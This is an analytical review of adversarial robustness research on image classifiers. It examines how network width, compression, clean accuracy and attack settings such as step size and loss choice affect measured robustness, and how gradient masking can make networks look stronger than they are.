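Attacks overestimated the robustness of the wide networks mainly because those networks had near-zero loss. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the Simple network lost when Lee and Chandrakasan fixed only the loss. All versions are trained on CIFAR-10, and only the one in the third column has weight decay.

| Attack | Width 4 | Width 4, weight decay | Width 16 | Width 4, batch normalisation |
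|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L-infinity 4/255 | 8.71 | 4.48 | 19.48 | 18.73 |
| PGD, L-infinity 4/255 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 4.51 | 6.16 |
| PGD, L2 0.5 | 2.84 | 0.57 | 15.29 | 12.68 |
| PGD, L2 1.0 | 3.79 | 2.14 | 19.62 | 9.45 |

Quadrupling the width made the overestimate between two and five times larger. The overestimate comes from the images with the largest logit margins. In the unregularised network of width 4, the average logit margin was 7.2 on images where FGSM at 8/255 succeeded and 18.7 on images where it failed.

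Lee and Chandrakasan leave the theoretical explanation open, but a plausible one is that training increases margins more in wider networks. Each logit is a weighted sum over the last hidden layer, which has 128 units at width 1 and 2,048 at width 16. If training changes every weight by a similar amount in the direction that favours the correct class, the changes add up over 16 times as many units in the wider network, so the margin grows faster. A wide network can also classify more of its training images correctly, and once it does, it can lower the loss on those images further only by increasing the margin.

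Weight decay counteracts this growth. The loss falls exponentially as the margin rises, so each further increase reduces the loss by less, while the penalty on large weights keeps rising. Eventually, a larger margin would add more to the penalty than it takes off the loss. But weight decay of ordinary strength doesn't prevent masking altogether. All the networks in the width comparison were trained with it, and nearly all of the widest one's ten-point advantage still came from faults in the attack.

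These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that small networks have unusually weak gradients. On CIFAR-10, only the wide networks showed gradient masking, while on the ballots two small networks showed it and larger ones mostly did not. Confidence fits both sets of results better than size does. A small network can reach huge margins on a task as easy as telling filled bubbles from blank ones, but a network may need many more units to reach them on photographs.

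### Later tests with ordinary training

Few later studies isolate the effect of size. *NERO-Net* (2026), which uses evolutionary search to design robust networks, notes that research on architecture often relies on adversarial training, which makes it hard to tell how much the architecture itself contributes to robustness.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) compares four network designs trained on 100 of the ImageNet classes. The table gives their accuracy in per cent after ordinary training. The attack budget was 0.25, which must be an L2 budget, since an L-infinity budget that large would ruin the images.

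| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 25.0 | 83.30 | 57.48 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 79.00 | 45.92 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 68.9 | 80.50 | 51.44 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalisation | 138.4 | 82.52 | 41.36 |

The smallest of the four networks is the most robust and the largest, VGG-16, is the least, but robustness doesn't fall steadily with size. The two in between, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50-2, have the most similar architectures, and the larger Wide ResNet-50-2 is more robust by 5.5 points. Clean accuracy doesn't explain the order either, since VGG-16 ranks second on clean images and last under attack.

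A failed attack can easily make a small network look robust, as *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) shows. The study compared ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2, a light network designed for phones. All three labelled at least 99.4% of MNIST digits correctly. Under PGD with budgets from 0.001 to 0.5, MobileNet's accuracy never fell below 69.6%, while the others dropped to 31.9% and 21.2%. John and Behmanush conclude that MobileNet defends well on this dataset.

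But one-step FGSM brought MobileNet down to 10.2%. PGD should do at least as well as FGSM, so it must have failed, either because of gradient masking or because of poor settings such as too few steps. The larger networks' scores are suspect too, because a budget of 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 is enough to turn every digit the same grey, which should bring accuracy down to about 10%. Random noise lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 7.3%, well below its lowest score under PGD, although the noise may not have been kept within the same limit.

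*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds a steadier benefit from size. Across models from ResNet-50 to the giant version of DINOv2, a vision transformer, it fits the attack success rate in per cent as

success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

Ten times as many parameters would thus lower the success rate by 13.4 points. The average covers random perturbations, geometric masks, pasted objects and standard sets of corrupted or redrawn images. None of these follow a gradient, so gradient masking can't have produced the trend, but the trend also doesn't show how close the nearest adversarial example is. The models also differ in their training data and methods, so size is unlikely to be the only cause.

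### Pruned, compressible and quantised networks

Compression studies test the effect of size more directly than comparisons between designs, because they can shrink a single network, but their results conflict. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that networks with 80% of their weights removed beat the full networks under FGSM and PGD at nearly every perturbation budget, on two datasets of images in different styles. It attributes this to a smoother loss with fewer directions to exploit. Lee and Chandrakasan's pruned network, trained with weight decay, also beat the full one under ordinary PGD, but that advantage almost vanished under a stronger attack. FGSM and PGD scores alone can't rule out that the advantage in *Domain-Aware Pruning* would vanish in the same way.

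Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, found the opposite effect and proposed a mechanism. They studied compressible networks, in which a few neurons or directions carry most of the weight, so the rest can be removed with little effect. Most of their comparisons keep the number of parameters fixed and change only how the weight is distributed.

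The mechanism is easiest to see in a single layer, whose singular values measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. The squares of these values add up to the sum of the squared weights. If that sum is 100, the layer can have 100 singular values of 1, or four of 5 and the rest zero. In the second case, an attack along one of the four directions changes the layer's output five times as much as an attack of the same size would in the first.

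Barsbey and colleagues tested this on MNIST using a network with one hidden layer of 400 units, holding the sum of squared weights constant. As they made the layer more compressible, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks aligned more closely with the strongest directions and moved the hidden layer's output further, as expected from the mechanism. Robust accuracy also fell with compressibility in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, under APGD at a quarter of the usual budget.

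Masking could produce such a result by protecting the less compressible networks, much as it protected Lee and Chandrakasan's unpruned one. The constant weight total and the measurements inside the network make this explanation less likely, at least in the MNIST experiment.

If a few dominant directions cause the damage, a compressed network that avoids them should be safer. Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks*, added a training penalty that limits the gap in strength between the strongest and weakest directions in each compressed layer. Their compressed networks were more than 94% smaller than the uncompressed ones and matched or exceeded their adversarial accuracy.

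Quantised networks store numbers at low precision to fit on small devices. This rounding disrupts their gradients, which can mask their vulnerability to attack. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) gets around this by training a second network to imitate the quantised one, attacking the imitation, and using the resulting adversarial images against the original. The two networks agreed on 82% to 84% of images. On CIFAR-10 the method cut a quantised network's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%, a drop of 47.3 points, compared with 19.7 for the best rival attack with partial knowledge of the network. On full-precision networks it did worse than existing attacks, which suggests that rounding had hindered those attacks on quantised networks.

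### Later tests with adversarial training

Adversarial training removes much of the near-zero loss that distorts comparisons between ordinary networks. When Lee and Chandrakasan applied their repairs to an adversarially trained WideResNet-28, its accuracy at 4/255 fell only from 67.6% to 66.5% under FGSM and from 65.6% to 64.8% under PGD. Masking can still occur, as it did in the robust digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained against L-infinity attacks. The classifier withstood L2 PGD even at a budget of 4.5 but was much more fragile against an attack that didn't use gradients. They suspect that the masking came from the first layer, which had learned to turn pixels into near-binary values.

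Among adversarially trained networks, the largest generally have the best scores. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) list four ImageNet classifiers, all trained with three-step PGD at 4/255. The table gives their percentage accuracy on the same 1,000 images, with both attacks also at 4/255.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD, 100 steps |
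|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0 | 42.2 | 46.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7 | 62.3 | 63.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8 | 60.1 | 61.7 |

AutoAttack lowers every score without changing the order, so a weak attack doesn't explain the trend. The smallest network's score drops the most, by 4.3 points, compared with 1.6 for each of the two largest. But ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and weaker data augmentation than the others, and the four networks differ in design, so its low score isn't due to size alone.

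How a network is trained can affect its robustness more than a large difference in size. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates the best balance between network size and amount of training data for a given amount of computing. A WideResNet with 79 million parameters, trained according to that estimate, reached 71.59% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. This was about a point above the previous record, set by a network with 267 million parameters that took as much computing to train. A larger network trained on 500 million samples then reached 73.71%, so scale still helped when the data grew with it. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) had found that extra computing improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training.

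*GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD from 51.70% to 56.94% with 21.4% fewer parameters. Its method starts with a smaller network, adds units during adversarial training and stabilises the weights. A version grown to the full ResNet-18 size scored 56.52%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the training method rather than the smaller final size.

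Two of the studies of ordinary networks also cover adversarial training. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, DenseNet-161 remained the most robust of the four designs at every training budget, despite having the fewest parameters. At the largest budget it kept 54.2% of its labels, while the others kept between 45.8% and 47.5%. In Barsbey and colleagues' tests, compressible networks were again easier to fool. Pruning never made a network more robust than the unpruned baseline, though the compressible network held up better when the researchers removed many filters.

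In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) examined how far all such networks are from the best possible result. Two images from different classes conflict if an attacker can turn both into the same picture, because no classifier can then label both correctly. They used these conflicts to calculate the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on a given set of images.

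At one L2 perturbation budget, the lowest possible error on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images of planes, birds and ships was close to zero. A large WideResNet trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, still misclassified about 60% of the images at that budget, hardly better than guessing among the three classes. A far more robust classifier was therefore possible, but larger architectures brought only small improvements at low budgets and none at high ones.

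## Do more accurate classifiers need a larger perturbation budget?

A network's size is a poor predictor of its robustness, but its clean accuracy could still be a good one, because a network that separates the classes better might also have a decision boundary farther from the images. Studies disagree about whether more accurate networks are more robust, partly because they measure robustness in different ways.

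### Robust accuracy and minimum perturbation

Most evaluations fix a budget and report robust accuracy. The alternative is to look for each image's minimum perturbation, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) defines as the solution of

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to argmaxᵢ zᵢ(x + δ) ≠ y

Here δ is the change to the image, x + δ must be a valid image, and argmax picks the class with the largest logit. An attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label. The true robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images whose minimum perturbation is larger than ε. Plotting this share against ε gives a robustness-perturbation curve. A test at a fixed budget gives one point on the curve, while the area under the curve is the average minimum perturbation, if images that are already misclassified are given a minimum perturbation of zero.

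Measuring robust accuracy at a single perturbation budget can miss a large difference between networks. Suppose an attacker needs a change of 1/255 to fool one network and 6/255 to fool another, whatever the image. At a budget of 8/255, both networks have a robust accuracy of zero, but at 4/255 the first scores zero and the second 100%. At the usual budgets, most ordinary networks score zero. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 93.81%. Ten steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031 reduced its robust accuracy to 0.00%, and a network with a closer decision boundary could not have scored lower.

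Differences between classifiers appear at smaller budgets. The same team trained two ordinary MNIST classifiers with clean accuracies of 99.20% and 99.51%. At a budget of 0.1, 59.83% of the first classifier's labels stayed the same, compared with 86.01% of the second's.

No formula gives the minimum perturbation of a deep network, so researchers estimate it with attacks. One method is a binary search that runs PGD at some budget, halves the budget if the attack succeeds, raises it if the attack fails, and repeats. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead minimises the squared length of the change plus λ times a loss on the logits, and searches for the λ that gives the shortest successful change. Both methods give only an upper bound on the true minimum, so a poor attack makes a network look robust under both measures. Binary search also assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget would succeed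 at any larger one, but this was not true of APGD on the ballot ResNet-20 trained with swatches.

### Two ImageNet comparisons with opposite results

Two early studies estimated minimum perturbations for well-known ImageNet networks, all with ordinary training.

| | Rozsa and colleagues | *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 8 | 18 |
| Clean accuracy | 56.8% to 74.9% | 41.5% to 82.7% |
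| Images | 10,000 training images that all eight networks label correctly | 1,000 validation images, minus each network's own errors |
| Attack | One gradient direction per image | Iterative FGSM and Carlini-Wagner, with a search for the smallest change |
| Wrong label | Any class, or the most similar one | A random class |
| Change needed on more accurate networks | Larger | Smaller, among selected networks |

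Rozsa and colleagues used three attacks: FGSM, a version that follows the raw gradient instead of its sign, and one that also raises the score of the most similar class. Each attack computes a direction once and moves the image along it until the label changes. For all three attacks, more accurate networks generally required larger changes to the image. For a photograph of a tiger shark, the raw-gradient attack fooled VGG-16 by changing pixels by at most 1 of the 255 brightness levels, but fooling ResNet-152 required changes of up to 9. Rozsa and colleagues suggest that more accurate networks learn features that make the classes more separable.

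However, following a single direction gives only a loose upper bound on the perturbation needed, because the attack never updates that direction. Confidence could also have favoured the accurate networks, because the test images came from the training set, where margins tend to be largest. Rozsa and colleagues list a gradient of exactly zero as one of the two ways their attacks can fail.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* used iterative attacks that succeeded on nearly every image. It also shows how much the iterations matter. With a random target class, one-step FGSM succeeded less than 3% of the time at every budget, while ten steps were enough for a high success rate on all 18 networks. For the L-infinity distance it fits the formula

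distance = 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(1 − clean accuracy)

This gives distances of about 0.038 (9.6/255) for AlexNet, which has a clean accuracy of 56.9%, and 0.011 (2.8/255) for NASNet, the most accurate network at 82.7%. VGG-16 has a larger distance than ResNet-152, the reverse of their order in the earlier study.

But the formula covers only the six of the 18 networks that are on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other network beats them on both accuracy and robustness. Among these six, higher accuracy must come with lower robustness, because otherwise one would beat another on both. The selection therefore guarantees a downward slope, and only its steepness and shape are findings. The formula also gives a distance of zero at a clean accuracy of 88.2%, although ImageNet networks have since reached 91.0%.

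Among the other 12 networks, accuracy and robustness have no simple relationship. One small MobileNet has a clean accuracy of only 59.1% but is among the easiest to fool. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks are slightly more robust in the L-infinity norm and mostly more accurate, so the two studies are compatible on this point. However, AlexNet withstands larger changes than far more accurate networks in the larger study, so accuracy does not guarantee robustness.

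Differences in the images don't explain the disagreement. Rozsa and colleagues kept only images that even AlexNet labelled correctly, which might be unusually easy for the better networks. But *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* finds the same trend when it repeats its test on the 327 images that all 18 networks labelled correctly. The choice of target class might explain more of the disagreement. An image could be close to a network's nearest boundary but far from its boundary with a random class, so in principle both rankings could be right. The weaker attack is the more likely cause, because the larger study needed more than one gradient to get its attacks to work.

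The second study has a measurement problem of its own. It divides the L2 distance by the number of pixel values, n, because its networks take images of different sizes. But changing every value by ε gives an L2 distance of ε√n, which becomes ε/√n after the division. A network with larger inputs therefore looks less robust even if each pixel has to change by the same amount, and NASNet normally takes larger images than VGG or AlexNet.

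Large logits make cross-entropy harder for an attack to follow, but confidence can also distort such comparisons in the other direction, because a fixed logit gap is harder to reach on a network with small logits. The Carlini-Wagner attack has an optional setting, κ, that requires the wrong class's logit to exceed all the others by a fixed amount. With κ = 40, the attack almost never succeeded on the MobileNet, although small changes were enough to flip its labels. The network's logits evidently don't spread far enough to produce that gap.

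### Thousands of networks with one training method

Famous networks differ in many ways. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) instead attacked all 6,466 distinct networks in NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue of small networks built from the same parts and trained in the ordinary way. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) trained the same designs adversarially. The table gives Spearman correlations on CIFAR-10, which equal 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255.

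| Training | Clean accuracy and FGSM accuracy | Clean accuracy and PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.891 | 0.322 |
| Adversarial | 0.989 | 0.985 |

With ordinary training, more accurate networks look much more robust under FGSM, but most of this relationship disappears under PGD. The trend that Rozsa and colleagues found could also mostly disappear under PGD. At 8/255, however, PGD reduces the accuracy of most ordinarily trained networks to nearly zero, so small accidental differences determine their ranking, and the weak correlation doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant. Measuring the smallest perturbation that fools each network would be a better test.

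The near-perfect correlation between clean and robust accuracy after adversarial training arises partly because robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. A network that barely learns the task must score low on both, and the catalogue contains weak designs as well as good ones. Among the best networks, the rankings by clean and robust accuracy agree less closely.

Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy removes this automatic part, because it gives the share of correct labels that survive the attack. For the four adversarially trained ImageNet networks that Reznik and colleagues list, the share under AutoAttack is 59% for ResNet-101, 67% for ViT-B/16, 76% for ConvNeXt-L and 78% for Swin-L. This share rises with clean accuracy across the four networks, but they also differ in size and training, which could have improved both scores.

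### The cost of adversarial training

Accuracy and robustness can rise together among adversarially trained networks even if adversarial training lowers accuracy. Bunzel's VanillaBench measures this drop in accuracy for 186 robust networks from RobustBench. It matches 184 of them with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture and subtracts the ordinary network's clean accuracy from the robust network's. The table gives accuracy in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

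| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Same, ten most robust | Mean gap | Mean gap, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 93.65 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 93.80 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 74.87 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 77.94 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

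On every dataset, the robust networks are less accurate on average than their ordinary counterparts, yet the ten most robust are more accurate than the average robust network. The correlation between accuracy and robustness therefore tends to be negative in studies that mix ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and positive in studies of adversarially trained networks alone. Neither correlation shows that accuracy itself moves the decision boundary, because the training method changes both accuracy and robustness in the first case, and newer methods, larger networks and extra data may improve both in the second.

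The size of the gap is uncertain. Just over half of the matches (94) use a related architecture because nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network with the exact one. On CIFAR-100 only ten matches are exact, and restricting the comparison to them shrinks the gap by 3.5 points. Other choices make the gap look smaller than it is. About a quarter of the robust networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had extra training data, and the ImageNet references were trained with older recipes, not improved ones. One robust ImageNet network beats its reference by 0.39 points.

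Bunzel did not attack the ordinary networks, so VanillaBench shows how much accuracy networks currently lose when they are made robust, but not whether fooling a more accurate ordinary network takes a larger perturbation budget.

### When two attacks disagree about the trend

Whether a more accurate classifier needs a larger perturbation budget can depend on the attack, even when the architecture, dataset and training method are fixed. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Fast adversarial training saves time by using a one-step attack to create the training examples. The paper's version adjusts the perturbation budget and the target probabilities for each image. When the network mislabels a training example, the method lowers the target probability for the most likely wrong class.

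They varied the strength of this last adjustment and measured accuracy in per cent. Each attack used ten steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows five of their eight settings.

| Strength | Clean | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.50 | 58.77 | 51.02 |
| 0.4 | 82.03 | 59.36 | 50.71 |
| 0.8 | 82.39 | 59.90 | 50.48 |
| 1.2 | 83.03 | 60.72 | 49.89 |
| 1.4 | 82.98 | 60.65 | 50.02 |

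Across all eight settings, clean accuracy correlates at 0.95 with accuracy under PGD and at −0.84 with accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack. The second correlation is fragile because it rests on a change of about one point. Varying a different part of the training targets gave a correlation of only about −0.1 between clean accuracy and Carlini-Wagner accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the split to the attacks' different aims. PGD pushes an image away from its own class towards any other, while the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the easiest wrong class. They argue that class boundaries become sharper as clean accuracy rises, which hinders PGD but helps the Carlini-Wagner attack.

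This may explain why PGD fails, but it doesn't make the images robust. True robust accuracy can't be higher than the lowest score, so the rise under PGD isn't evidence that the boundary moved away from the images.

PGD overestimated the finished network's robustness. Robust accuracy was 60.44% after ten PGD steps and 59.33% after 50, but 49.86% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 48.08% under AutoAttack. The extra PGD steps helped little, which suggests that the loss was the problem. The training targets give some probability to every wrong class, so the cross-entropy gradient may again be split among several of them. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

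Changing the attack also reverses the ranking of two methods. LAS-AWP, which trains on ten-step attacks, scored 56.37% under ten-step PGD, four points below the new method, but 49.46% under AutoAttack, more than a point above the new method. A comparison of accuracy with robustness therefore needs several attacks with different losses, and an image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them.

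### Why accuracy and robustness might conflict

A theoretical argument for a conflict comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They invented a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features is y times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

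A single weak feature carries almost no information about the class, but averaging d of them reduces the noise to 1/√d. If η = 3/√d, the average lies, in expectation, three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign gives the right class more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, η is only 0.03. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 2η = 0.06 towards the wrong class changes the expected average from ηy to −ηy, so the same classifier is wrong more than 99% of the time. A shift of that size barely changes the strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1.

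Using the strong feature as well doesn't help a classifier that must be 99% accurate. On 5% of unmodified inputs the strong feature is wrong, and the classifier can afford to mislabel at most a fifth of those, since a fifth of 5% is 1%. On the rest it must side with the weak features. After the attack, an input with a correct strong feature looks exactly like an unmodified input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier therefore labels at most a fifth of these attacked inputs correctly, which gives a robust accuracy of at most 0.2 × 95% = 19%. In general, with a clean error of at most e,

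robust accuracy ≤ e · p / (1 − p)

for any attack with a budget of at least 2η. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a clean accuracy of 95% and keeps all of it at any budget below 1.

In this task the more accurate classifier needs a far smaller budget, and gradient masking plays no part. The result assumes that the strong feature is imperfect, since with p = 1 a classifier could be fully accurate and robust, and that the budget is large enough to reverse the weak features. The averaging classifier is fragile because its accuracy comes from many weak features, and accuracy itself isn't the direct cause. If η grew while d stayed the same, the classifier would become more accurate and would also need a larger budget.

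Experiments on real images give some support for a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Tsipras and colleagues found that linear MNIST classifiers became more accurate but less robust as they used more of the weakly predictive features. Adversarial training improved accuracy on unperturbed images when training images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but lowered it when the researchers trained on the full datasets.

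### The reply from class separation

Yang and colleagues argue that real image classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. They measured the smallest L-infinity distance between images of different classes, after excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images.

| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
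| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of classes) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

Every distance is more than twice the usual budget, so no allowed changes can turn two images from different classes into the same image. If the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class nearest to the input stays correct under any change smaller than r. An unmodified image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other, so such a change leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from the rest.

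The invented task does not meet this condition, because its noise has no limit and inputs from the two classes can be arbitrarily close together. The two results are therefore compatible. A conflict can be unavoidable in some tasks, but Yang and colleagues found no sign that it is on these datasets.

Their argument relies on an ideal classifier that needs the distance to every image that could belong to a class, but a real classifier has only the training images. Wide separation is also a weak condition, because L-infinity distance depends only on the pixel that differs most, and two unrelated photographs nearly always differ a lot somewhere. Even when a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a perfectly accurate linear one is easy to learn.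 The robust classifier is hard to learn because the tasks use arbitrary yes-or-no functions of the corners of a high-dimensional cube, so examples at some corners give no information about the others.

Separation also makes comparisons across datasets misleading. MNIST digits are easier to classify and farther apart than CIFAR-10 photographs, so MNIST classifiers tend to be more accurate and to require larger perturbation budgets to fool. This would produce a positive correlation between accuracy and budget even if accuracy had no effect on robustness within either dataset. The ballot images raise the same problem because clear bubbles are easy to label and widely separated.

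Some of the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods, since changes to training can improve both. On SVHN, Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to the adversarial training method TRADES. Clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10%, and accuracy under ten steps of PGD rose from 54.37% to 62.41%. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied CIFAR-10 training images that a network labels correctly but can mislabel after a change of 0.8/255. Using weaker attacks on these images during training raised clean accuracy and had almost no effect on robustness. Weakening the attacks on all the other images made the network much less robust.

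### Accurate classifiers that withstand noise

A classifier can also look robust because random changes rarely fool it. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The median test accuracy was 95.80%, and a gradient attack fooled the networks on a median of 89.96% of test images. The researchers tried 2,000 random changes on each image where the attack succeeded. With random changes up to twice the L2 length of the attack's change, at least one altered the label for only 0.17% of these images. The share rose to 2.57% with changes up to five times the length, and to 40.57% with changes up to ten times the length. On ImageNet, random changes up to ten times as long as the attack's fooled a ResNet-50 on only 2.5% of the images where the attack had succeeded.

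The explanation lies in the number of dimensions. If the boundary is flat near the image and lies at a distance ε, a random change of length up to δ crosses it with a probability of at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

where n is the number of pixel values. A random change spreads over all n directions and moves only slightly in the one that matters. For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072, and with δ = 10ε the probability is at most one in ten million.

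At these odds, 2,000 random changes should have fooled the networks on at most 0.02% of images, but they did so on 40.57%. Real boundaries may curve towards the image in other directions, or the gradient attack may have overestimated the minimum perturbation. If the true distance were half of what the attack found, 2,000 tries would almost certainly cross a flat boundary. Such overestimates are plausible because the attack searched along a single direction, as in the study by Rozsa and colleagues.

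Sutton and colleagues also analyse a simple model in which accuracy can rise while the typical distance to the boundary stays about the same. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, the centres are 2ε apart, and a flat boundary lies halfway between them. The balls overlap heavily when ε is small, but in high dimensions almost all of the points lie close to the plane that passes through their ball's centre parallel to the boundary, so they are about ε from the boundary. With ε = 0.05 and points spread evenly through each ball, accuracy is at least 98.9% in 3,072 dimensions and practically 100% in 150,000, while the typical minimum perturbation is about 0.05 in both cases.

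Real images don't fill a ball evenly, since neighbouring pixels are strongly related. The team extends the results to other distributions and to moderately curved boundaries, but the guarantees then depend on how the data lie around the boundary. Accuracy doesn't weaken the attack in the simple model either. The gradient of the loss points straight at the boundary for every input, so an attacker can find the smallest change that reaches it unless the classifier's logits are large enough to cause rounding or underflow.

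## Do attacks on accurate classifiers need more iterations?

Evaluators limit the number of steps in an attack as well as the size of the change, because each step costs a forward and a backward pass through the network. An attack can need many steps for several reasons:

- Its steps are too short to reach the decision boundary quickly.
- The loss surface is curved or jagged, so the gradient keeps changing direction or leads to a local peak.
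- The attack makes its steps proportional to the gradient, and the gradient is tiny.
- The gradient is exactly zero. More steps then change nothing, and the attack needs a new starting point or a different loss.

A slow attack is therefore only weak evidence that the boundary is far away.

### Steps times step size

An attack that takes N steps of size α can move a pixel by at most Nα. If an image's minimum perturbation is d, an attack that starts from the original image needs at least d/α steps. A classifier with a more distant boundary therefore takes more steps to fool, but halving α also doubles the minimum number of steps without any change to the classifier.

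In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, PGD needed a median of three steps, each of 1/255, to fool the ordinary ResNet-50. At least half of the images on which PGD succeeded therefore had an adversarial example within 3/255.

An attack that starts from the original image can use its whole budget ε only if its N steps of size α satisfy Nα ≥ ε. After a random start it may need twice as many steps, because a pixel can begin at one end of the allowed range and have to finish at the other. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, the attack needs four steps from the original image and up to eight from a random start.

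Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran an attack that couldn't use its budget. They trained a small network to detect intrusions in network traffic records, with every feature rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. They attacked it with ten PGD steps at each of ten evenly spaced budgets from 0 to 0.30. The last column of the table gives the mean accuracy across the budgets, in per cent.

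| Attack | Step size | Greatest possible change | Budgets it can't fully use | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.005 | 0.05 | 8 of 10 | 77.6 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 0.10 | 6 of 10 | 76.1 |
| PGD | 0.02 | 0.20 | 3 of 10 | 72.4 |
| PGD | 0.05 | 0.50 | none | 67.9 |
| PGD | 0.10 | 1.00 | none | 67.4 |
| FGSM | whole budget | whole budget | none | 71.3 |

PGD beats FGSM only at the step sizes that let it use every budget in full. Rajhans and Khawarev explain the result differently, but they add up ten steps of 0.01 to 0.30 instead of 0.10. They also argue that projection keeps PGD away from the edge of a small budget, but projection places any value that overshoots exactly on the edge. They recommend a step size of ε/N, which lets a feature reach the edge only if all N steps move it in the same direction.

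### Tiny and zero gradients

L-infinity PGD takes full-length steps however small the gradient is, because it uses only the signs. An attack that adds a multiple of the raw gradient slows down as the classifier's confidence rises. Suppose a classifier has two classes and a logit margin M that is a linear function of the pixels. Each step of the attack then lowers the margin by

k / (1 + exp(M))

where k depends on the chosen multiple and the pixel weights. With k = 1, the attack needs 10 steps to flip an image with a margin of 2, about 22,000 for a margin of 10, and about 485 million for a margin of 20. Yet the last image is only ten times as far from the boundary as the first. In this case a weak gradient really does make an attack slower, but the cause is confidence rather than accuracy.

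Rounding error can make a gradient as useless as a zero gradient. Lee and Chandrakasan plotted the loss around a CIFAR-10 image whose computed loss was zero. Moving the image along the network's own gradient didn't raise the loss even at 16/255, but moving it along the gradient of a separately trained network raised it easily.

### Weight decay and curvature

Some networks have usable gradients but still take many steps to fool. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 without regularisation and another with weight decay that increased during training. They attacked both with PGD at an L2 budget of 0.5, after correcting the attack for near-zero losses and for units that switch on or off.

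After five iterations, the network with excessive weight decay kept 7.11% of its labels, while the unregularised network kept 0.12%. After 100 iterations, the network with excessive weight decay kept less than 0.1%, so nearly all of its apparent advantage came from stopping the attack early. Its decision boundary could still be slightly farther from the images, because a small difference in distance can't be detected with a budget that fools both networks on almost every image.

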